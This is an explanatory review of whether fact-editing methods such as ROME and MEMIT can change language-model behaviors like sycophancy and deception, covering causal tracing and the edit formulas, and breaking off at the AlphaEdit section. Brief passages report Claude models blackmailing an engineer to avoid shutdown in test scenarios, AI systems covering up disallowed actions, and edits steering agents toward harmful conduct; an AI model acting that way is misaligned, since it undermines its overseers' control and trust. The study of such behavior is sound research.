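# Can Model Editing Methods Built for Facts Change a Language Model's Behaviors and Dispositions?

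## Facts, behaviors and dispositions in a language model

Model editing techniques change how a trained language model responds to particular inputs without retraining the whole model. The field developed around editing facts. For example, a researcher might make a small change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The best-known methods of this kind, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, are locate-and-edit methods, which pick a site in the network that seems to hold a piece of information and compute a direct change to the weights there.

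However, much of what people want to change in a language model isn't a fact. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests, flatter their users or deceive them, and no particular name in the prompt triggers these behaviors. A method that can make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may or may not be able to make it flatter users less. Answering that question requires some understanding of what happens inside the network.

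### From tokens to the next word

Current assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly run on an architecture called the transformer, which is also the main object of study for the researchers whose work the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives; it adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step through one layer as

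$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at token position *i* after layer *l*, *a* is the contribution of the attention heads, and *m* is the contribution of the MLP layer.

Attention heads carry information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers process each position separately and hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution.

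An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The incoming vector passes through one of them and a simple nonlinear function, and the result is what editing researchers call a key. The other matrix multiplies the key and returns an output vector, the value, which goes into the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat this output matrix as an associative memory, in which a given key calls up a given value. (Attention heads have keys and values of their own, which are unrelated.)

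### A fact has a name in it

The editing literature represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (*s*, *r*, *o*). In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is "Space Needle", the relation is being located in a city, and the object is "Seattle". A researcher tests for the fact by giving the model a prompt with the subject and relation and checking whether the model continues with the object.

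Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing and found evidence that GPT-style models recall such facts in MLP layers around the middle of the network, while processing the last token of the subject. The key that forms at the end of "Eiffel Tower" is much the same wherever the name appears, so an editor can change the value this key retrieves and leave the rest of the matrix nearly unchanged.

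Suppose a user claims that 17 plus 26 is 44, and the model answers 43. The user replies, "No, that's wrong, I'm certain of it", and the model apologizes and agrees. Tying a correction to "17" and "26" would at best protect that one sum, and the model may give way just as easily over a date, a diagnosis or the merits of a poem. The user's last message is an entity-free prompt, meaning that it contains no named thing to which an edit could be tied.

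### Behaviors and dispositions

A behavior here means a describable pattern in a model's output. Refusal is declining a request, usually because the request is harmful. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Deception is output that leads someone toward a false belief when the model can produce the true answer. Researchers can already count instances of each. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) among the failures that have public benchmarks.

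A disposition is a tendency to show a behavior across many different situations. A single sycophantic reply is a behavior, but a model that tends to give way to pushback whatever the subject has a sycophantic disposition. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, use the word in nearly this sense, for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action, and tested 25 models on them. Models often endorsed statements like "think before acting" on the questionnaire but then recommended the impulsive option to a user, which suggests that asking a model about its tendencies is a poor way to measure them.

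It is uncertain how stable language models' tendencies are. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five persona instructions, such as neutral, utilitarian and corporate, and scored the 25 combinations on their values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for 21%, which is evidence that some tendencies persist when the prompt changes but many do not. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is more skeptical that such tests reveal stable traits. One known problem in human testing is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that outputs from a sample of conditions can be consistent with more than one underlying disposition. A model that keeps its answer in fifty arithmetic disputes might resist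 pushback in general, or only in arithmetic. It is safest to use "disposition" to mean only a pattern that holds across varied situations, without any claim about an inner character.

### Ways to change a model

Locate-and-edit methods are one of several ways to change what a model does. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired output. Learned editors such as MEND use a second network, trained beforehand to convert the fine-tuning gradient from a single example into a compact weight change. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, often with a few demonstrations. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods from all of these families on factual edits.

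Activation steering comes from a different line of work and has targeted behaviors from the start. The usual method doesn't require a subject. It uses a steering vector, which is the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a behavior and when it does not. Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model runs makes the behavior more likely, and subtracting it makes the behavior less likely.

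### What the scores for a fact edit measure

The usual evaluation of a fact edit has three parts, and the standard example is CounterFact, a benchmark by Meng and colleagues. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The efficacy score is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new object (Rome) a higher probability than the old one (Paris) on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on rewordings of that prompt. The neighborhood score is the share of prompts about nearby subjects, for which the old object is still correct, where the model still gives the old object the higher probability. For example, the edited model should still place the Louvre in Paris. Yao and colleagues call the corresponding properties reliability, generalization and locality, and apply a stricter standard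 that requires the model's top answer to be right or, for locality, unchanged.

Meng and colleagues report these results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in percent:

| Method | Prompt used for the edit | Paraphrases | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

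Nearly every editing method can make a model give the new answer to the edited prompt. It is harder to make the change hold across other wordings without also changing facts about similar subjects, and ROME does this far better than the alternatives. Fine-tuning a model to give a new location for the Eiffel Tower quite often changes its answer for the Louvre too.

These scores work well for facts, but they can't establish that a disposition has changed. The paraphrases reword the relation and generally keep the subject's name, so they cover a narrow range even for facts. When Yao and colleagues replaced the subject with an alias or synonym, ROME's accuracy on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 37%. The neighborhood score requires neighboring subjects, and there are none when the edit concerns how a model responds to a user's insistence. CounterFact also compares the probabilities of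 two specified objects, whereas a model can flatter or deceive in many different wordings and over several paragraphs. An edit that made a model hold firm on 17 plus 26 in every phrasing of the dispute would get perfect efficacy and paraphrase scores even if the model remained as sycophantic as before about everything else.

Dispositions need tests that fact scores lack, most obviously a test of whether the changed tendency appears in new situations unlike the ones used to make the edit. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, shows how a narrow test can mislead. It examined fictional scenarios in which Claude models sometimes took seriously unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Plain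 examples of good conduct lowered the misbehavior rate from 22% to 15%, and examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not improve results on separate automated audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best result on the scenarios and also did better on the audits. The study used ordinary training rather than a locate-and-edit method, but with any intervention, testing only on scenarios like the training examples can make a narrow fix look general.

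The change also needs to be selective, which means that it stays out of situations where it doesn't belong. Breadth alone is easy to achieve. A model that refuses every request will refuse harmful ones in every new situation, and a model that contradicts everybody is no longer sycophantic. With a selective change, a user who points out a real mistake should still get agreement, a pharmacist who asks about dangerous drug combinations should still get an answer, and a model edited against deception should still be able to write a lying character in a novel. Selectivity is the counterpart of the neighborhood score for facts, but somebody has to decide where the boundary of a behavior lies, whereas the correct answer about the Louvre was a matter of fact.

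The last test is whether the edit leaves the model's other skills intact. Fact editors don't always pass. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-J scored about 52% on unrelated commonsense tasks after a ROME edit, and about 75% after a MEMIT edit or with in-context editing, which changes no weights. The risk is presumably greater for behaviors, since an edit that affects many situations has more chances to disturb something else. When Chen and colleagues trained models out of ten alignment failures, they measured general capability and used a held-out benchmark and multi-turn audits to test how broadly the change held.

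### The hope of repairing tendencies directly

Editing a disposition directly in the weights would be attractive because a developer would not need to assemble thousands of training examples and hope that they generalize. If sycophancy were stored in one place in the network, the developer could rewrite it there and leave the rest of the model as it was. People interested in AI safety saw this possibility soon after ROME appeared. Some were thinking of John Wentworth's idea of "retargeting the search", in which someone with good enough tools for understanding a network could find the internal process it uses to search for ways to reach a goal, and redirect that process toward a better goal.

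Jacques Thibodeau (2022) tested ROME with this hope in the forum post *But is it really in Rome?* and was disappointed. After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-2 wrote fluently about a tower in Rome as long as the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt reversed the subject and object, the model wrote about the Colosseum, as if it had not been edited. An edit to "cheese" had no effect on "fromage", though it sometimes affected "cheddar" and other cheeses. Thibodeau judged the techniques "much too finicky" for retargeting anything, but acknowledged that ROME was never meant for that. The tests were informal, and Thibodeau reported that the results varied with the prompt. At least the dependence on the subject's name, however, follows from how the edit works.

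Better fact editing wouldn't necessarily change a model's behaviors or dispositions either. Another forum essay, *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, imagines a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from helping people find poisonous mushrooms and manages to scramble every fact the model holds about them. A model with a harmful goal could still talk users into careless foraging, or relearn the facts from a document that someone pastes into the conversation. Removing the facts leaves the goal intact, so the essay calls for research on editing goals and actions directly. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes a rather cunning model, but the distinction between facts and goals also applies to more ordinary cases. A sycophantic model can often produce the right answer to a sum, and correcting its arithmetic wouldn't stop it from agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

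In 2023, Yao and colleagues described personality, emotions, opinions and beliefs as "relatively uncharted territories" for model editing. The practical need to correct unwanted behaviors has grown since then. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into tracing such behaviors to their causes, partly because of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) proposes editing the ethical conduct of AI agents as one would edit a fact, which it calls Behavior Editing. It reports success in steering agents toward both benevolent and harmful conduct within specific scenarios.

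## Causal tracing of facts, and whether it shows where to edit

To use a locate-and-edit method, researchers must first choose where in the model to edit. Meng and colleagues chose by causal tracing, in which they damaged the model's input, restored internal activations one place at a time, and measured which restorations brought back the original answer. Researchers could run the same experiment on refusal or flattery by changing what they damage. But tracing only helps them choose where to edit if edits work better at the sites it identifies, which several groups have tested for facts.

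### Three runs on one prompt

GPT-2 XL continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Tracing this fact takes three kinds of run.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at each token position after each layer.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the model still receives the question but loses most of the information about which landmark it concerns.

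The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one chosen token and layer, the researcher replaces the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must carry information that matters for the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a grid of effects.

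Write *o* for the correct answer, P[*o*] for its probability in the clean run and P\*[*o*] for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise, and the indirect effect of a single hidden state, are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where the first term of the second formula is the probability of *o* after the restoration. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a trace of a similar Space Needle prompt in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. The total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.301, that state's indirect effect would be 0.3.

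### The peak at the end of the name

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions of the grid stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject ("le" in "Space Needle") in the middle layers. Restoring only that token's state after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

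A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so the researchers also restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. Restoring one layer's contribution made almost no difference, so they had to restore ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP contributions then recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. The peak therefore indicates a range of layers rather than a specific one.

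A further experiment tested whether the effect of restoring a clean hidden state depends on the MLP layers. The researchers restored the state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that a clean early state helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it. States in higher layers depended much less on the MLPs, and freezing attention produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

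Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, though attention in the first layers mattered more. Individual facts can differ from the pattern. For example, when the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows".

To connect tracing with editing, Meng and colleagues applied ROME, which writes a new fact into one MLP layer, across the layers and token positions of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best at layer 18, close to the traced peak. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they compared only averages, so ROME could work well in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to where any particular fact is stored. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

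### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made the comparison separately for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact by restoring five MLP layers at a time and scaled the effects so that 1 meant full recovery of the original probability. The layers where the effect peaked varied widely from fact to fact. ROME and MEMIT work well in layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts the peak was in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

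They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers, from the first to the last. Their measure of success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with larger tracing effects at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at -0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

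ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so edit success varied little between facts and tracing had little to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's weaker results at the last layer. Still, the high scores are some evidence against the idea that an editor must find the right layer, since ROME also succeeded in layers where tracing found little. Paraphrase scores varied for reasons other than layer, but tracing explained little of that variation. Layer alone explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%.

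The researchers also considered whether most facts are spread across all the layers. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

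Inserting a falsehood might be the wrong task for this test, because the location of the old fact may not matter much to a new one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning restricted to either one layer or five. In their example, the standard edit moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. For each task, the table shows a method for which tracing helped the most and the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that each regression explained.

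| Task | Goal of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Make "Sweden" more likely | Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | ROME | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Erasing | Make "Spain" less likely | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Amplifying | Make "Spain" more likely | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4 | 43.6 |
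| Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The result for erasing is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help remove it. Forcing has little practical use. The researchers designed it to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with the same noisy input and the same goal of recovering the true answer. Tracing helped most with forcing, but it explained only 3.2% of additional variance. Even then, someone editing a model would do better to ignore the trace and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

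### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where a model's representations carry information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing requires finding where a change to the weights can override that information. A strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer might outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. They summarized this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

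They had some reservations about it, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. The evidence on how interchangeable layers are is open to interpretation. Meng's group cited *Of Non-linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao et al., 2021) as showing that layers can change order with minimal effect, while Hase's group cited it as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

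Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a more specific mechanism. In one model they studied, an MLP layer's key has 3,072 entries but its value has only 768, so at least three quarters of the key space's dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Keys can still differ between subjects along those dimensions, because information in the residual stream passes through every layer on its way to where the model uses it. A rank-one edit can connect such a difference to an output that later layers respond to, which changes the model's answer even if the edited layer had no part in producing the original one. The researchers call this activating a dormant pathway.

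Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. For each edit, they constructed an approximately equivalent intervention along a single direction in the layer's activations, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix normally discards, every rewrite score fell below 0.001, so the intervention relied almost entirely on that part. They don't regard this as a fault in ROME, since an editing method is allowed to create a new pathway, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

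### What holds up in later work

The original negative result came from tests using short English prompts with factual completions on two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues warned that larger models, other forms of knowledge and other localization methods might give different results.

They also accepted that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other positions, as tracing had suggested, though they noted that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence here too. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They traced two such models and two conventional ones of matching size, and in all four the early peak was in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Edits to the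 diffusion models worked best at that token and much worse at positions after the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped only partly with the traced ones, so the researchers chose layers by trying them. The finding about position is therefore more dependable than the one about layers, but it is of no direct use for a prompt that names no entity, because there is no last subject token to edit.

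For choosing a layer, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, extended the evidence to a 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma3-12B. They edited each fact at every layer to find its own best layer, and compared the results with those from the single layer that did best on average. The single layer was usually almost as good. Its weakest results came on a dataset called WikiBio, where rewrite accuracy was as follows:

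| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The gap was often smaller elsewhere. On CounterFact, an improved version of ROME reached 94.2% in GPT-2 XL at the layer chosen by tracing and 95.9% at a layer chosen from the model's gradients. Datta and colleagues also found that tracing beats picking a layer at random. Tracing seems to be a rough guide to which part of a model is good for editing, but it gives little information about individual facts. The best layers differed between models but varied little between datasets, and a sample of 10% of the facts was enough to find a good one. Someone editing a behavior could likewise skip the tracing and test a range of layers on a small sample, if the editing method works in at least one layer.

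Some results are more favorable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a version of Gemma3 that handles images and text, edits at traced layers scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalization, compared with 70.9 for edits at the last three layers. Both studies compare averages for a few configurations, as Meng's group did, so they don't contradict the finding about individual facts.

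Tracing results can also shift with the model, the wording and the way researchers damage the input. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar MLP peak, but in models based on Qwen the early attention layers mattered more. Park and Jo, however, found that the main peak in a larger Qwen model was still in the MLPs, with a secondary one in early attention. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a few examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), rewording a prompt for one fact about the Eiffel Tower moved the peak among layers 12, 16 and 20.

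The location of the peak also depends on the type of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, while particular instances of the same kind of knowledge peaked in layers 13 to 15. If one rule can peak in different layers depending on how the prompt expresses it, a disposition that appears in many kinds of conversation may well have no single peak.

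Causal tracing's use of noise is another weakness. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that adding noise to the subject can identify different sites than replacing it with a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that noise only slightly weaker than the original level can leave the model able to answer correctly, and that researchers had largely stopped using the noise-based version by then.

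Causal tracing itself may be the problem, and a better way of locating facts may help editing methods, as *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer, and reports that tracing leads editing methods to change more of the extraction components, which makes the edits less robust. Tracing is still a common way to choose which layers to edit, sometimes with a separate check of that choice. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also compared eight ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

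### Whether a successful edit reveals a location

Researchers also often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where something is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this inference on truthfulness, which is closer to a behavior than to a single fact, using Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An existing method uses simple classifiers to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same edit to 16 random heads had much less effect, so truthfulness seemed to be located in the chosen heads.

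Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to be as effective as possible at a given set of heads. With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training across all the heads, but random sets of 16 were often just as good. They then tested 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. Five of them each matched training across all the heads, though none of the five had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores fixed answers instead of writing its own.

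## How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write a new fact into the weights

Once researchers have chosen a layer, the locate-and-edit methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the second weight matrix of its MLP so that the matrix returns a new value for the subject's key. The methods differ in how they limit the effect on other keys. ROME edits a single fact. Researchers developed MEMIT because ROME broke down after a few dozen facts, and AlphaEdit because repeated MEMIT edits damaged models.

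### A matrix that works as a memory

With *W* for the second matrix, *h* for the vector that enters the layer, *k* for the key (a long list of activations) and *m* for the value, the layer computes

$$m = Wk, \qquad k = \sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(h))$$

Here γ rescales the incoming vector, *W*<sub>in</sub> is the layer's first matrix, and σ is the nonlinear function between the two matrices.

The comparison with a memory comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which points out that an MLP layer has almost the same formula as an older type of network with explicit memory cells. It conjectures that each hidden unit responds to some pattern in the text and has its own output vector, which favors the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by how strongly its unit responds. For ROME, Meng and colleagues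 treated the whole list of activations as one key, rather than considering each unit separately.

A single matrix can store many pairs of keys and values. If the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix

$$W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T + \dots$$

stores them perfectly, because multiplying it by *k*<sub>1</sub> returns *v*<sub>1</sub> and every other term vanishes. Keys in a language model overlap, however, so a change made for one key also alters the output for others. An edit about the Eiffel Tower could leak into answers about the Louvre, or into prompts that have nothing to do with Paris.

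To keep such leaks small, the editing methods assume that training left *W* with the smallest possible total squared error over everything it stores. This assumption is convenient but only approximate, because training minimizes errors in predicting text, and nobody has a list of the pairs that *W* is supposed to hold.

### ROME: one fact in one layer

ROME starts with the key. The researchers run the model on text that ends with the subject and record the activations that enter *W* at the subject's last token. These vary with whatever text comes before the name, so ROME averages them over 50 short random prefixes *x*<sub>j</sub>, which the model itself generates:

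$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Gradient descent then searches for the value, a vector *v*<sub>\*</sub> that makes the model produce the new object when the vector replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. The model's weights stay fixed during this search. The search also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model doesn't start treating the tower as a different kind of thing.

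The last step is to store the pair. Write *r* = *v*<sub>\*</sub> − *Wk*<sub>\*</sub> for the gap between the new value and the one *W* currently returns. The change Δ must satisfy Δ*k*<sub>\*</sub> = *r*, and many matrices do. ROME uses the one that adds the least squared error over the existing keys *K*. This error depends on the keys only through the matrix *C* = *KK*<sup>T</sup>, and the solution is

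$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

*C* is the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys. It records how large each coordinate usually is and which coordinates tend to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Its overall scale doesn't matter for ROME, since *C* appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

The result is a rank-one edit. Whatever the prompt, it can only add some multiple of the same vector *r* to the layer's output. For a key *k*, the share of *r* that it receives is

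$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

### An example with two coordinates

Real keys have thousands of coordinates, but an illustrative example with two is enough to show how *C* works. In this example, *C* = diag(100, 1), so the first coordinate is large in most prompts and the second is usually small. The subject's key is *k*<sub>\*</sub> = (10, 3). Its first coordinate is typical, but its second is three times the usual size, so the second coordinate distinguishes this subject.

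Multiplying by *C*<sup>−1</sup> gives (0.1, 3), and the denominator is 0.1 × 10 + 3 × 3 = 10. A paraphrase that mentions the same subject might have the key (9, 3). Its numerator is 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, so it receives 99% of the edit. An ordinary prompt with the key (10, 0) has a numerator of 1, so it receives 10%.

Without *C*, the share would depend only on the plain overlap between the keys. The ordinary prompt would receive 92% of the edit and the paraphrase 91%, so a fact about one landmark would affect nearly everything. Dividing by how common each coordinate is makes the edit depend on what is unusual about the key. A subject's name supplies something unusual, but a prompt without a subject might not.

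### What ROME achieved, and what it missed

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* presents ROME mainly as a test of whether middle MLP layers store facts, and says it is not a practical way to train models at scale. In GPT-J, ROME scored 78.9% on neighboring subjects and fine-tuning one layer scored 10.3%, a wider gap than in GPT-2 XL. Both methods scored above 96% on the edited CounterFact prompts and their paraphrases.

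The edits also affected longer text. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine, but its description of the physicist Robert Millikan didn't become medical. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate the ROME models' text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

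An edited model can score well on these tests and still make crude errors. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models were also very confident in "English" when the prompt was "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". This may be partly because ROME inserts the new value at the end of the name, before the model has read "is not". CounterFact's scores don't include negated prompts, so they don't reflect this failure.

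### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in tests on GPT-J, ROME worked well for 10 successive edits but was already degrading at 32. The paper's alternative, MEMIT, inserts a batch of facts in one calculation.

MEMIT drops ROME's requirement that *W* return each new value exactly. It looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old pairs and the new ones together. If the columns of *K*<sub>1</sub> are the new keys and the columns of *R* are the gaps between the new values and the current ones, the change is

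$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

The number λ sets how much weight the old keys get relative to the new ones, and a typical value is 15,000. A larger λ protects old knowledge but weakens the new facts, so the scale of the old-key term matters, unlike in ROME. In the two-coordinate example with λ set to 1, the subject's key receives 91% of the intended change, the paraphrase 90% and the ordinary prompt 9%. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective that differ mainly in whether they require an exact fit to the new facts.

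MEMIT also divides the work between layers, since earlier research had found that smaller changes to the weights make edits more robust. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector *z* that produces the new object when it replaces the residual stream after layer 8 at the subject's last token. MEMIT then changes the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap between the current state and *z*, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. In general, with *L* as the last layer, layer *l* is responsible for

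$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

The method recomputes the activations after each layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, with these results in percent:

| Method | Prompts used for the edits | Paraphrases | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
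| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each score compares the probabilities of two objects, so a broken model gets about half of the comparisons right by chance. ROME's scores are therefore weak evidence of partial success. MEND left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning made the new answers more likely but made the model's writing very repetitive. MEMIT kept the text nearly as varied as before, and it also worked on the larger GPT-NeoX, where it scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%.

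When there were only a few edits, ROME's carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME fits each new fact exactly. Both methods have trouble with reversed prompts. Teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple doesn't teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook.

### AlphaEdit: keeping edits away from old keys

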